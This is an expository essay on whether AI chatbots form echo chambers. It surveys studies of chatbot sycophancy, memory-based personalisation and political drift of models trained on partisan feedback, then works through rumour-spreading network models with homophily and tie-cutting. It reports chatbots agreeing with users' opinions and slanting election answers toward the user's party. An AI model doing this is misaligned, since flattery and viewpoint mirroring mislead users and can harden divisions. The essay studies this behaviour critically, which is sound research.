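# Echo Chambers as a Model for AI Chatbots: Homophily, Personalised Answers and Diverging Beliefs

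## The comparison and the four steps it depends on

An echo chamber is a group whose members hold the same belief and hear it almost only from one another. Critics of social media made the term familiar, and researchers now apply it to AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. For example, a Democrat and a Republican in Texas might each tell ChatGPT that the cost of living matters most to them and ask whom to vote for in the Senate race. Neither gets an outright recommendation, but the two answers stress different things, and each leans a little towards the user's party. Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) sent similar questions through the ChatGPT accounts of 160 US users just before the 2026 midterm elections. CITP's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports a small lean of this kind when the chatbot can draw on its memory of the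 user.

These two voters have each spoken only to the same chatbot. Neither has fallen out with anyone or joined a circle of like-minded friends. Whether they are in an echo chamber depends partly on how one defines the term and partly on what happens after they receive their answers.

Homophily is the tendency of people to connect with others who are like them, and here the relevant likeness is a shared belief. *Homophily on social networks changes evolutionary advantage in competitive information diffusion* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) models two rival rumours spreading among people who drop contacts they disagree with, and it treats homophily and the echo chamber as the same phenomenon. It helps to distinguish them, because homophily is a tendency in individuals, while an echo chamber is a state that a group may or may not end up in. People who prefer like-minded company can still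 have relatives who vote differently.

Personalisation means adapting a chatbot's answer to what the system knows or infers about the user. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user, flatter them or favour the view they seem to hold. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of sycophancy. (LLMs are large language models, the systems that write a chatbot's text.) Agreement sycophancy is excessive agreement or flattery, as when a user describes a quarrel with a flatmate and the chatbot finds no fault in the user's conduct. Perspective sycophancy is excessive mirroring of the user's viewpoint, which can happen without agreement. For example, a chatbot can frame a news story in conservative terms for a conservative reader without endorsing anything. The Texas example is also of this subtler kind.

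Jain and colleagues concede that the point at which mirroring becomes "excessive" is a normative question, so no measurement can determine where personalisation stops and sycophancy begins. Some cases are clear. Giving an expert a shorter answer is personalisation, while it is sycophancy to tell a user that a false claim is true because the user believes it. But an answer on tariffs that opens with consumer prices for one voter and with factory jobs for another could be called either.

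### Chatbots as echo chambers of one

Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues (2024) made the comparison early and bluntly in *Large Language Models Are Echo Chambers*. They fed opinionated inputs to five chatbots and labelled each reply as agreeing or disagreeing with the input. All five tended to agree, some more strongly than others. Nehring and colleagues concluded that chatbots are echo chambers in the sense that they tend to share their users' opinions, and drew a parallel with the earlier criticism of Facebook.

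One person and one agreeable chatbot are enough to satisfy this definition. It doesn't require a network in which people cut ties or pass beliefs to one another. Nehring and colleagues measured something close to what others call sycophancy, in chatbots from early 2024 that are now long out of date. Agreement is also ambiguous evidence. A chatbot may agree with an opinion because the user voiced it, or because it would have given anyone the same view. Only the second kind of chatbot would tell our two Texans the same thing, and finding out which kind a chatbot is requires asking it about the same issue from both sides.

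The looser usage has persisted, and it covers quite different fears. Bleick, Feldhus and colleagues (2024), in *German Voter Personas Can Radicalize LLM Chatbots via the Echo Chamber Effect*, gave chatbots biographical details of German politicians and voters and used the term for the sycophantic replies. Shomik Jain, in MIT News' *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, warns that people who outsource their thinking to a chatbot over a long period may end up in "an echo chamber that you can't escape". *The Lock-in Hypothesis* uses the phrase more widely, for a loop in which models learn beliefs from people, reinforce those beliefs in what they write, and learn the reinforced beliefs in turn. It predicts a loss of diversity, with existing ideas locked in, which is nearly the opposite of two camps moving apart.

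### How a chatbot comes to know its user

A chatbot can favour its user's side only if it has some indication of which side that is, and the conversation often provides one. A user who complains about mail-in ballots and then asks who won a debate has given a fair hint. Jain and colleagues had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks in a single unbroken conversation, averaging about 90 queries each. Two models then guessed each student's politics from that record, and the students rated the guesses. 71% of the students rated GPT 4.1 Mini's guesses at least somewhat accurate, and 45% said the same of Claude 4 Sonnet's. The mirroring of viewpoints rose only where the model could guess the user's politics accurately.

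Memory carries such information from one conversation to the next. OpenAI's first version, from April 2024, was a list of saved facts. OpenAI's *Dreaming* gives the example of a user who asks ChatGPT to remember a trip to Singapore in July. The list went out of date and missed anything nobody had thought to save. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that builds a picture of the user from many past chats. The 2026 version is based on this process and also updates the picture over time, so that a planned trip becomes a past one. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, memory can also draw on the user's standing instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, and it can shape the search queries that ChatGPT sends to the web. The effect on search queries matters for politics because two users may then get answers built from different search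 results.

Users mostly do not decide what goes into the record. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined 2,050 memory entries from ChatGPT histories donated by 80 people. For 96% of the entries, they found no explicit request to store anything. They detected requests by looking for words such as "remember" and "save", so the exact figure depends on their word list, but the imbalance is too large to be a product of the method alone. They also classed 52% of the entries as psychological information, which includes emotions, desires and beliefs.

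Other companies offer much the same. Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* presents memory as the alternative to "one-size-fits-all responses". Anthropic's *How does Claude's memory work?* describes individual topics that Claude saves during a chat. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, the feature is on by default for individual users, but saving sensitive topics is off.

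In the last stage, the system gives the model the stored information along with the new question. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), a framework for auditing AI agents, reproduces this stage in its simplest form by placing a single line, such as "The user identifies as a Republican", just before an election question, in a message hidden from the user. Our two Texans get different answers from the same model because it receives different text for each of them.

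CITP notes that even with memory switched off, a model can often see the user's full name and rough location.

### Systems that share their users

The discussion so far has assumed one chatbot, but in practice there are several, and they serve many of the same people. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) gives the share of US adults who ever use each of seven chatbots: 44% for ChatGPT, 24% for Gemini, 17% for Copilot, 14% for Meta AI, 8% for Grok, 6% for Claude and 3% for Character.ai. These shares add up to 116%. Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports from the same survey that only about half of adults use chatbots at all, so the average user must use more than two.

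When systems share users in this way, a user's history can also move between them. PPC Land, a trade publication, describes tools that let people in the UK transfer their memories and entire chat history from a rival assistant to Gemini. The new system can then start with the old one's information about the user. Systems may also learn from the same people's feedback. OpenAI may use personal chats and remembered information to improve its models if the user leaves the relevant setting on. While memory immediately changes what one user reads, such training changes the model for everyone who uses it, including people who never gave feedback.

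People who have two chatbots on their phone may not consult both about politics. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits* describes people who switch between chatbots depending on the task, and someone could use Gemini for shopping and Grok for the news. The Pew figures show that user bases overlap, but not whether the audiences for political answers do.

### Two readings of the comparison

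It is now possible to say what the comparison with a social network might mean, and there are two quite different versions of it.

On what may be called the tailoring reading, the users are the nodes of the network, as people are in a model of rumours, and a single system tailors its answers to each of them. Users with different beliefs drift apart, or become more fixed in their existing views, because the system answers them differently. An ordinary echo chamber depends on who talks to whom, but here everyone talks to the same system, and users can separate without dropping any contacts. This is a problem for explaining the separation with the rumour model, because in that model cutting ties causes it.

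On the drift reading, the systems themselves move apart. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, call this process a "centrifugal alignment spiral". Users choose the system that suits their politics, and each system learns from the feedback of the audience it has attracted. The systems grow more different, which influences the next round of choices. They name three conditions for this process. Political identity must influence which model people choose, feedback from a particular audience must change a model lastingly and beyond the examples it trained on, and users must notice the resulting differences enough to act on them. They offer evidence for the first two conditions and a simulation for the third, but they have not tested whether people respond to the particular differences that such training creates.

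A user who leaves a disagreeable chatbot for a congenial one behaves rather like a person who drops a disagreeable friend. To that extent, the drift reading is closer to the rumour model. But a chatbot in the spiral gradually takes on the average opinion of its users, whereas a friend in the rumour model does not adopt the average opinion of his listeners. A shared user base should also limit the drift, because systems that learn from the same mixture of people are less likely to diverge. When Törnberg and colleagues pooled the feedback of both parties in a small training experiment, most of the divergence disappeared.

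The two processes could replace each other or add to each other. If one chatbot gives Democrats and Republicans each answers they find congenial, neither group has much reason to leave, and the systems may never drift apart. Or people may first pick a congenial system and then receive tailored answers inside it. Törnberg and colleagues raise both possibilities. In their training runs, the model family that drifted least between audiences adapted most to a label that identified the user's party. This is only a hint of a trade-off, because they trained just one model per family for that comparison.

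### The four steps

Four steps have to occur in sequence for either reading to describe a full echo chamber rather than just an agreeable chatbot.

The first step is *sorting*, in which people with different beliefs come to use different sources. The drift reading requires this step, but the tailoring reading does not, because a single system may separate its users by itself. Surveys provide some evidence of sorting, but when one finds more Republicans on a particular chatbot, it is hard to know whether the reason is politics, age, price or an employer's choice of software. Experiments that let people choose a system under controlled conditions provide better evidence. Törnberg and colleagues rely on one with 1,884 American participants, who earned money for accurate answers and so had a reason to put quality ahead of party.

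Next, people with different beliefs must receive different answers to the same question. This is *differing content*. Auditors look for it by putting identical questions to a chatbot under different user profiles, invented or real, and comparing the answers. A chatbot rarely gives the same answer twice, even to the same person, so CITP sent every question four times from each account, twice with memory on and twice with it off, to compare the differences that memory makes with ordinary variation. Sorting alone does not guarantee differing content, because rival chatbots may all answer alike.

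*Reinforcement* is the step at which what people receive makes their existing belief stronger or more extreme. An audit can't show this, however large the slant it finds, because it examines answers rather than people's beliefs. The evidence has to come from experiments that randomly assign people to different chatbots or kinds of answer and measure their opinions before and after. Such experiments can also measure polarisation, the distance between the average positions of groups that start on opposite sides. If a chatbot moves everyone to the left by the same amount, it changes opinions without increasing polarisation. Chatbots might even weaken existing beliefs or bring opposing groups closer together, since Törnberg and colleagues cite work in which language models helped people find common ground and corrected deeply held false beliefs.

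The remaining step is *transmission*, in which a belief formed or strengthened in one person passes to others. Models of rumours are built on this step. With chatbots it is the hardest step to observe, because the conversation is private and what the user later repeats in person leaves no record. Researchers can observe public traces, such as AI answers that people post, quote or paste into an argument. If transmission fails, chatbots might still harden many people's opinions individually, but those people would not be hearing the opinions from one another.

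## The rumour model with rewiring, step by step

The rumour model of Liu and colleagues is one of a family of models borrowed from epidemiology, in which a claim passes between acquaintances much as a cold does. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020) later published it in a physics journal as *Homogeneity trend on social networks changes evolutionary advantage in competitive information diffusion*, which calls homophily "homogeneity trend".

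### States and rules

Suppose two rumours reach a town. Claim 1 is that the local hospital will close, and claim 2 is that it will stay open. At any moment each resident is in one of three states: a spreader of claim 1, a spreader of claim 2, or ignorant, which here means spreading neither. The model treats a resident who has never heard about the hospital the same as one who talked about it constantly last month and then lost interest.

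Traditional rumour models have a further state, the stifler, for someone who knows the rumour but no longer passes it on, as de Arruda, Rodrigues and colleagues (2016) explain in *Unifying Markov Chain Approach for Disease and Rumor Spreading in Complex Networks*. Some models also include forgetting, which turns a spreader back into an ignorant person. Liu and colleagues' model has forgetting but no stiflers. This makes it an SIS rumour model, in which someone can take up claim 1, drop it, and later take up either claim.

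In each time step, a spreader of claim 1 passes it to each ignorant neighbour with transmission probability λ1, and a spreader of claim 2 does the same with probability λ2. (A neighbour is anyone with whom the person has a tie.) Each spreader also has a probability μ of dropping the claim in each step. If μ is 0.1, people spread a claim for ten steps on average.

When an ignorant person hears both claims in the same step, they take up claim 1 with probability α, the population preference, and claim 2 otherwise. At α = 0.5 the two claims are equally likely to be taken up, and at α = 0 everyone who hears both takes up claim 2. Because α is the same for every resident, it can represent a town that is inclined to believe good news about its hospital, but not one where only some families are.

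Under the last rule, two neighbours who spread rival claims cut their tie with rewiring probability p in each step. One of them then forms a new tie with someone elsewhere in the network who does not spread the rival claim, such as a fellow believer or an ignorant person. The total number of ties therefore stays the same.

No one can argue a spreader out of a claim. A resident who says that the hospital will close will keep saying so even if ten neighbours say the opposite. To change sides, the resident must first drop the claim and become ignorant, and the neighbours' views have an effect only after that.

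### A worked example

For example, an ignorant resident might have three neighbours who spread claim 1 and two who spread claim 2, with λ1 = 0.25, λ2 = 0.2 and α = 0.3. Each of the first three fails to pass on claim 1 with probability 0.75, so all three fail with probability 0.75³, or about 0.42. The other two both fail to pass on claim 2 with probability 0.8² = 0.64. Multiplying these probabilities and their complements gives the probabilities of the four possible cases.

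| What the resident hears in this step | Probability | What the resident does |
|---|---|---|
| Neither claim | 0.42 × 0.64 = 0.27 | Stays ignorant |
| Only claim 1 | 0.58 × 0.64 = 0.37 | Takes up claim 1 |
| Only claim 2 | 0.42 × 0.36 = 0.15 | Takes up claim 2 |
| Both claims | 0.58 × 0.36 = 0.21 | Takes up claim 1 with probability 0.3, claim 2 with probability 0.7 |

The resident therefore takes up claim 1 with probability 0.37 + 0.3 × 0.21, or about 0.43, and claim 2 with probability 0.15 + 0.7 × 0.21, or about 0.30. The probability of staying ignorant is 0.27. If the two neighbours who spread claim 2 stopped spreading it, the probability of taking up claim 1 would rise from 0.43 to 0.58.

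α applies once the resident has heard each claim at least once within a step, no matter how often either is repeated. One neighbour telling the resident claim 1 therefore counts as much as several telling them claim 2.

### From one resident to the whole town

In the example, we knew what each neighbour was spreading. To follow a whole population over many steps, Liu and colleagues use the microscopic Markov chain approach. In a Markov chain, the probabilities for the next step depend only on the present state. "Microscopic" means that the equations follow each person separately instead of averaging over everyone. Gómez, Arenas and colleagues developed the approach for a single disease in *Discrete-time Markov chain approach to contact-based disease spreading in complex networks* (2009).

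For person i at time t, let s1 and s2 be the probabilities of spreading claim 1 and claim 2, and let g be the probability of being ignorant. These three add up to 1. Let a(i, j) equal 1 if i and j have a tie and 0 if they do not. The probability that i does not hear claim 1 in this step is a product over everyone else in the network:

q1(i, t) = ∏ⱼ [1 − a(i, j) · λ1 · s1(j, t)]

The formula for q2 is the same with λ2 and s2. In the worked example, the three neighbours were certain to be spreading claim 1, so the product came to 0.75 cubed. An ignorant person then takes up claim 1 with probability u1 and claim 2 with probability u2:

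u1 = (1 − q1) · q2 + α · (1 − q1) · (1 − q2)

u2 = q1 · (1 − q2) + (1 − α) · (1 − q1) · (1 − q2)

In both formulas, the first term covers people who hear only the one claim, and the second covers people who hear both. The probabilities for the next step follow:

s1(i, t + 1) = (1 − μ) · s1(i, t) + g(i, t) · u1(i, t)

s2(i, t + 1) = (1 − μ) · s2(i, t) + g(i, t) · u2(i, t)

g(i, t + 1) = μ · [s1(i, t) + s2(i, t)] + g(i, t) · q1(i, t) · q2(i, t)

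Tomorrow's spreaders of claim 1 are today's spreaders who have not dropped it, plus the ignorant people who have just taken it up. A computer can find which claims survive on a given network by repeating these lines for every person until the numbers stop changing.

The product in the formula for q1 is correct only if the neighbours' states are independent. Gómez and colleagues state this assumption and argue that it holds in most complex networks because their irregular structure keeps correlations from lasting. Their equations for one disease closely matched direct simulations on networks of up to 100,000 nodes. However, the assumption is least safe in echo chambers, the case that matters most here, because a person's neighbours there resemble one another by definition.

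### Two claims on a fixed network

Liu and colleagues ran their simulations on random graphs of 1,000 people with an average of ten ties each. In a random graph every pair of people has the same chance of a tie, so there are no families, workplaces or parties at the start, and any camps that appear later must come from the rules. Each claim began with ten spreaders. They ran each simulation for 500 steps and repeated it 100 times.

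With rewiring off, λ2 at 0.2 and α at 0.5, the outcome depends on λ1, which sets how easily claim 1 spreads. Claim 1 dies out when λ1 is at most 0.16, both claims survive between 0.16 and 0.3, and only claim 1 survives above 0.3. The two claims can therefore coexist for a long time without anyone cutting a tie, so this alone is not evidence of an echo chamber.

This coexistence is a little surprising, because Sahneh and Scoglio (2013), in *May the Best Meme Win!*, found that two mutually exclusive contagions cannot both survive if they travel over the same network. Their model is similar but runs in continuous time, where two events never happen at exactly the same moment. The results seem to differ because of the rumour model's rule for hearing both claims at once, which favours whichever claim is rare.

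A rough calculation shows how, treating every resident as average and setting μ at 0.1. If claim 2 is the only claim in town, about 90% of residents are spreading it at any time, and the remaining 10% or so have recently dropped it. Each of these ignorant residents hears claim 2 about 1.8 times per step on average but can take it up only once, so much of the telling has no effect. If a few residents then start spreading claim 1, each has about ten neighbours, of whom one is ignorant. That neighbour has an 86% chance of also hearing claim 2 in the same step, and at α = 0.5 someone who hears both claims chooses claim 1 half the time. An ignorant resident who hears claim 1 therefore takes it up with probability 0.57. Each spreader recruits about 0.59 × λ1 new people per step and has a 0.1 chance of dropping the claim, so claim 1 spreads if λ1 is above 0.17, even though claim 2 has a λ of 0.2.

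The simulated boundary was 0.16. With the claims swapped, the same calculation predicts that claim 2 dies out once λ1 passes about 0.29, compared with 0.3 in the simulations. So this simple account explains nearly all of the coexistence. It also implies that coexistence depends on the length of a step. If steps were so short that people hardly ever heard both claims in the same step, α would have almost no effect and the rare claim would lose its advantage.

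### What happens when people cut ties

With rewiring, whether two residents keep their tie depends on what they spread, and the ties they keep then affect what they spread next. Liu and colleagues write this as a coupled Markov chain. The chain's state consists of everyone's current state and the complete list of ties, which together determine the probabilities for the next step.

Rewiring has almost no effect at first because, with ten spreaders of each claim among 1,000 people, only about one of the roughly 5,000 ties connects two rivals. But at λ = 0.2 each early spreader recruits about two people per step, and within about five steps most of the town is spreading one of the two claims. By then a large share of all ties connect people who disagree.

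In the clearest demonstration, Liu and colleagues set p to 1, so that rivals cut their tie at the first opportunity. They used λ1 = 0.2, λ2 = 0.15, μ = 0.1 and α = 0. With these values, claim 1 spreads more easily, but everyone who hears both claims prefers claim 2. By step 15 the network had split into one part with 520 spreaders of one claim and another with 368 spreaders of its rival. The remaining 112 people were ignorant.

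These are echo chambers in the full sense of the term. The split also keeps claim 1 from dying out, because people in its camp never have to choose between the two claims. On a fixed network with the same settings, almost everyone who hears claim 1 also hears claim 2 and chooses claim 2 instead, so by the rough calculation above, claim 1 dies out unless λ1 exceeds about 0.36.

The 112 ignorant people mostly belong to one of the two camps. With μ at 0.1 and hardly anyone left who has not yet heard a claim, most of them have just dropped one and will take up a claim again within a step or two. If people still have around ten ties each, about 90% of a camp spreads its claim at λ = 0.2 and about 88% at λ = 0.15. The gap between 520 and 368 must therefore come almost entirely from the sizes of the camps, which would be about 580 and 420 people. The final balance between the claims thus depends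 on how many people were in each camp when the network split.

### Why weak and strong homophily have opposite effects

In the simulations, weak homophily (low p) made the weaker claim die out faster, and only strong homophily (high p) protected it. Liu and colleagues explain this by two opposing effects of rewiring.

Rewiring makes spreading more efficient. A tie between two rival spreaders transmits nothing, because neither can take up the other's claim. If one of them replaces it with a tie to an ignorant person, the claim can spread along the new tie. *Coevolutionary dynamics of information spreading and heterophilic link rewiring* (Choi and Min, 2023) isolated this effect in a model with one piece of information, where spreaders drop ties to people who already have the information and look for people who don't. More rewiring increased the share of the population that became informed,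 but it did not change how contagious the information had to be to spread at all.

Choi and Min had no rival claims, so their result does not show which claim benefits when two compete. In the model of Liu and colleagues, greater efficiency benefits the stronger claim and speeds up the loss of the weaker one. When the weaker claim is also the less preferred one, this is probably because ignorant people now have more active spreaders of both claims around them, so they more often hear both in the same step, and each time α favours the stronger claim.

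The opposing effect is isolation, which protects the weaker claim. A tie between spreaders of rival claims may transmit nothing at first, but if one of them drops their claim, that person becomes ignorant again and can pick up the other claim through the tie. Rewiring prevents this only if people cut the tie first. With μ at 0.1, there is a 19% chance in each step that at least one of the two people will drop their claim. If p is 0.01, they cut the tie before that happens in only about 5% of cases. The camps then remain well connected, so greater efficiency harms the weaker claim and isolation barely protects it. If p is 1, no such tie lasts long enough to matter, and people who drop a claim are surrounded by their own side and soon take it up again.

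Strong homophily can keep a losing claim alive, and in some simulations it reversed the result, so that the claim with fewer spreaders on a fixed network ended with more than its rival. Liu and colleagues found this only where the losing claim spread more easily than its rival but was less preferred. At α = 0.3, the reversal happened for λ1 between 0.227 and 0.33. They found no other kind of reversal in the further checks in their appendix.

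The restriction makes sense because the preference parameter α matters only when someone hears both claims in one step, and in a divided network nobody does. Separation therefore removes the preferred claim's advantage, but the claim that spreads more easily keeps its own and has also recruited faster in the opening steps. A claim that is less preferred and also spreads less easily may survive in a camp of its own, but nothing in the rules would put it ahead.

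The upper end of the range fits this explanation. With λ2 at 0.2 and μ at 0.1, the rough calculation has the two claims spreading equally on a fixed network when λ1 is about 0.34. Above that value, claim 1 already leads on a fixed network, so there is nothing to reverse. The lower end is slightly above 0.2, the value at which the claims would spread equally well, probably because preference still matters while the camps are forming.

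In the hospital example, a reversal would mean that the reassuring rumour ends up with more believers as long as neighbours who disagree keep talking to each other, because most people who hear both versions prefer it. If those neighbours stopped talking, the alarming rumour would end up with more believers.

### What is proved and how long a split lasts

For a fixed network, Liu and colleagues derive a map of the outcomes from the Markov chain equations. With rewiring, they write down the chain, but it is far too large to solve. Even without counting the possible networks, 1,000 people with three states each can be arranged in 3 to the power of 1,000 ways, a number with 478 digits. The finding that echo chambers form therefore comes from simulation. No theorem shows that the network must split or gives the value of p at which it will.

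Basu and Sly (2015) prove such a theorem for a simpler model in *Evolving Voter Model on Dense Random Graphs*, where people always hold one of two opinions. Whenever the process picks a tie between two people who disagree, one of them either copies the other's opinion or moves the tie to someone else. If copying is rare enough, a large network will almost certainly split quickly into two disconnected communities with opposing opinions, each with about half the people. The proof doesn't carry over to the model of Liu and colleagues, where networks are much sparser and people can forget opinions. But it shows that such a split need not be an accident of one set of simulations.

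The rules of Liu and colleagues allow an informal argument for why a split lasts. People cut ties only with rivals and form new ties only when they cut old ones, so rewiring stops when no tie between rivals is left. It could start again if an ignorant person still had friends on both sides, because on taking up claim 1 that person would be tied to a spreader of claim 2. The split becomes permanent when no chain of acquaintances, however long, leads from a spreader of one claim to a spreader of the other. From then on, no ties change, an ignorant person in the first camp can hear only claim 1, and no event within the model can reconnect the two sides.

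The number of camps depends on where people look for new contacts. *How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks* (2026) compares two ways of rewiring in a model of opinions. The network split into two main parts when people could connect to anyone in it, as they can in the model of Liu and colleagues, but into many smaller parts when they could look only nearby.

The split is permanent, but the claims eventually die out. People keep dropping and retaking them inside each camp, and once a claim loses its last spreader, nobody is left to pass it on. As long as λ is below 1 and μ is above 0, there is always some chance that all remaining spreaders drop their claims in the same step while no ignorant person takes one up. In a finite population, this must happen sooner or later. The state in which everyone is ignorant is therefore the only absorbing state, meaning the only one the process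 can never leave. De Arruda and colleagues make the same point about the ordinary SIS model of a disease, where the only absorbing state is the one without infection.

In practice, both claims would take extremely long to die out. Notarmuzi, Flammini and colleagues (2023), in *Critical avalanches of Susceptible-Infected-Susceptible dynamics in finite networks*, explain that above the threshold for spreading, the average time until extinction grows exponentially with the size of the network. With ten ties per person and μ at 0.1, a single claim needs a λ of only about 0.01 to spread, and the values in the simulations were at least fifteen times higher. A run of 500 steps gives a typical resident time to take up and drop a claim about 45 times. That is long enough for the competition between the claims to settle, but far too short for both to vanish. When Liu and colleagues report that a claim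 survives, this means only that it is still circulating after 500 steps.

### Belief without strength

A resident in this model either spreads a claim or does not, with no degrees of conviction. Someone who has spread claim 1 for a hundred steps is as likely to drop it as someone who has just taken it up, and that likelihood doesn't depend on how many of their ten neighbours agree. The model therefore leaves out the process described in everyday talk about echo chambers, in which people grow more certain of a view because everyone around them repeats it.

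It does produce behaviour that can look similar from outside. If a member of a camp has nine neighbours who spread claim 1, at λ1 = 0.2, this person will drop the claim after ten steps on average, but then has about an 87% chance of taking it up again in the next step. Someone who asked at random moments would nearly always find the person believing claim 1 and might conclude that the belief was deeply rooted. In fact the person has repeatedly given it up, and has returned to it each time because no neighbour was spreading another claim. In a mixed network the same person would change sides from time to time.

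*The SIS Competition Model for Conflicting Rumors* (Takiguchi and Nemoto, 2026) comes somewhat closer to belief in the usual sense. In its model, people who stop spreading a rumour keep the opinion behind it, which affects how readily they take up the next rumour they hear. But there too, a person supports one side or the other, and the strength of that support does not vary.

The model of Liu and colleagues can therefore explain how a claim survives when it would otherwise have died out, and how believers in rival claims lose all contact with each other. It cannot explain reinforcement, because the only positions are claim 1, claim 2 and neither, and the distance between someone who spreads claim 1 and someone who spreads claim 2 never changes. If people in an experiment became more extreme after talking to a chatbot, the model would have no variable to represent that change.

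## Other network models and evidence from real social networks

The results of Liu and colleagues depend on many modelling choices, such as how people decide between two claims they hear at once and where they look for new contacts. Other modellers have chosen differently. By comparing their results, we can see how far three findings hold generally: rival claims both survive, people who cut ties end up in separate camps, and strong homophily protects a losing claim.

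### Coexistence through contact

In the model of Takiguchi and Nemoto, everyone supports one of two opinions and is either spreading the rumour that favours it or keeping quiet. A quiet supporter who hears their own side's rumour may start to spread it. If they hear the rival rumour, they may change their mind and spread that one instead. As in the model of Liu and colleagues, nobody can convert a person who is spreading a rumour, but spreaders eventually lose interest and fall quiet. There is no network, so anyone can meet anyone.

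Epidemiologists describe a disease by its reproduction number, the number of people one case infects. Takiguchi and Nemoto need four such numbers, because each of the two rumours can spread among quiet supporters of either side. The table adapts one of their examples to the two hospital rumours. Each entry is the number of people one spreader would recruit before losing interest if everyone else belonged to the group at the top of the column.

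| | Quiet people who think the hospital will close | Quiet people who think it will stay open |
|---|---|---|
| Rumour that it will close | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Rumour that it will stay open | 1.7 | 0.5 |

The two rumours can coexist stably only if the one that contradicts what the audience believes has the higher number in each column, as it does here, and the numbers are high enough overall to keep people talking. The reassuring rumour bores people who never expected the hospital to close, and with a value of 0.5 it would soon die out among them. But it is news to people who expect a closure, and it survives by converting them. Takiguchi and Nemoto's formulas imply that about 18% of the town would be spreading one rumour or the other at any time.

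Making the reassuring rumour more interesting to its own supporters can cause it to die out. If we raise the 0.5 in the table, both rumours can survive up to a value of 0.72. Between 0.72 and 1, both die out. The reassuring rumour converts so many people that too few believers in the closure are left to sustain it, and its own supporters can't sustain it alone. Above 1, its supporters can sustain it alone, and it takes over the town. Takiguchi and Nemoto conclude that a correction can eliminate belief in fake news only if the correction is interesting enough to survive on its own.

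In the split town of Liu and colleagues, each claim survives because its believers never meet the other side. The reassuring rumour here depends on such contact, and would die out if its spreaders lost their ties to the other side. So rival claims can both survive without an echo chamber, as they can on Liu and colleagues' fixed network. Telling the explanations apart would mean following individuals, because coexistence through contact requires a steady flow of people changing sides, whereas people in a divided network keep returning to the same claim.

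The contact explanation depends on that flow, which is a weakness because people rarely change their minds about politics. When Takiguchi and Nemoto made changes of opinion rare, coexistence disappeared and one side always won. In one pair of simulations, opinion A won when it started with 57% of the population and lost when it started with 56%.

The larger side has an advantage, even though no rule makes people follow the majority, because the number of quiet supporters on each side settles at a level that doesn't depend on the side's size. In these simulations, about 28% of the population are quiet supporters of A. If A has 60% of the population, fewer than half of its supporters are quiet, but if A has 40%, more than two-thirds are. Only quiet people can be converted and only spreaders can convert others, so a side becomes more vulnerable as it shrinks.

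Takiguchi and Nemoto acknowledge that opinions coexist where people rarely change their minds, and that their mechanism can't explain those cases. They expect that in a network with separate communities, each opinion could dominate one of them. Separation therefore remains a plausible explanation for lasting political disagreement, even though two rumours can also survive without it.

### Dropping contacts and finding new ones

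The finding that people who drop contacts they disagree with end up in separate camps holds up much better. *Social Influence and Unfollowing Accelerate the Emergence of Echo Chambers* (Sasahara, Chen and colleagues, 2019) found the same result in a model that resembles Twitter and differs from the rumour model in almost every detail. Opinions are numbers between −1 and 1, and each user sees a screen of recent messages from the accounts they follow. Users' opinions move towards the average of the messages close enough to their own view, and they ignore the others.

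For example, a user at 0.2 who tolerates differences of up to 0.4 might see messages at 0.4, 0.5 and −0.6. The first two average 0.45, and if the user moves halfway towards that average, they end up at about 0.33. The message at −0.6 doesn't change the user's opinion, but the user may unfollow the account that posted it and follow another one.

Separate, internally uniform groups formed much faster when both influence and unfollowing were present, even in small amounts. Influence alone could still produce clusters of opinion after a long time, but the network did not change. Unfollowing alone could split the network, but only very slowly.

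Sasahara and colleagues also varied how users found a replacement. Some picked a random account, others the account that first posted a message a friend had reposted, and others an account that had recently posted something they agreed with. All three methods produced opinion clusters similar in number and diversity. If people keep unfollowing accounts they disagree with, they will eventually follow only accounts they agree with, even if they choose replacements at random. The third method more than doubled the speed at which the clusters formed. The second roughly doubled the number of closed triangles, in which a user receives the same message both directly and through a shared contact, and produced more accounts with very large followings.

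*How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks* seems to contradict this, because its network broke into many small camps instead of two when people could look for new contacts only among friends of friends. Its model is an adaptive voter model, like the one Basu and Sly analysed. Many people also ended up with no ties, and in networks that started with tightly knit neighbourhoods, a typical camp held only about 8% of the population. One opinion was also less likely to spread to almost everyone.

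The two results may still be compatible. Sasahara and colleagues counted clusters of opinion, while the voter model result refers to the number of disconnected pieces of the network. Ten disconnected groups that all hold the same opinion would count as one cluster but ten pieces. A recommendation system that suggests friends of friends could therefore split a society into disconnected groups without adding any new opinions.

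The permanence of the split is less robust. In Liu and colleagues' model, two separated camps can never reconnect. Timpanaro (2025), in *Emergence of echo chambers in a noisy adaptive voter model*, lets people occasionally change opinion at random, which could represent any influence from outside their circle, such as a television report. Someone in the red camp may then turn blue and replace a red neighbour with a blue contact in the other camp, which links the two camps again. In simulations with about 1,000 people, frequent random changes kept the network together as one community, while frequent rewiring produced communities that each had a clear majority opinion. The boundary between these outcomes was much the same whatever the number of opinions. Echo chambers can therefore persist despite random opinion changes, but only while people cut ties fast enough to offset the new links between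 camps.

None of these models can produce an opinion more extreme than those present at the start. In the voter models people only switch between fixed opinions, and in the Twitter-like model they move towards an average. Sasahara and colleagues use "polarisation" for a division into distinct groups, whether or not the groups' opinions are extreme. They note that other researchers have modelled pressure towards more radical opinions, which their own model leaves out. The voter and Twitter-like models therefore share the rumour model's gap concerning reinforcement.

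### When homophily helps the truth

In the models so far, people believe or ignore what they hear without checking it. Merlino, Pin and Tabasso (2020), in *Debunking Rumors in Networks*, let them check. Half the population leans towards a true message and half towards a false rumour. Someone who hears either message decides how much effort to put into checking it. They learn the truth if the check succeeds and keep their initial leaning if it fails. Homophily, written β, is the share of a person's meetings that are with people who lean the same way.

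Let h be the chance that people successfully verify a message that goes against their leaning, and l the chance for a message that agrees with it. In the long run, the number of people who believe the truth for each person who believes the rumour is

(1 + h) / (1 − h) − 2β · (h − l) / (1 − h)

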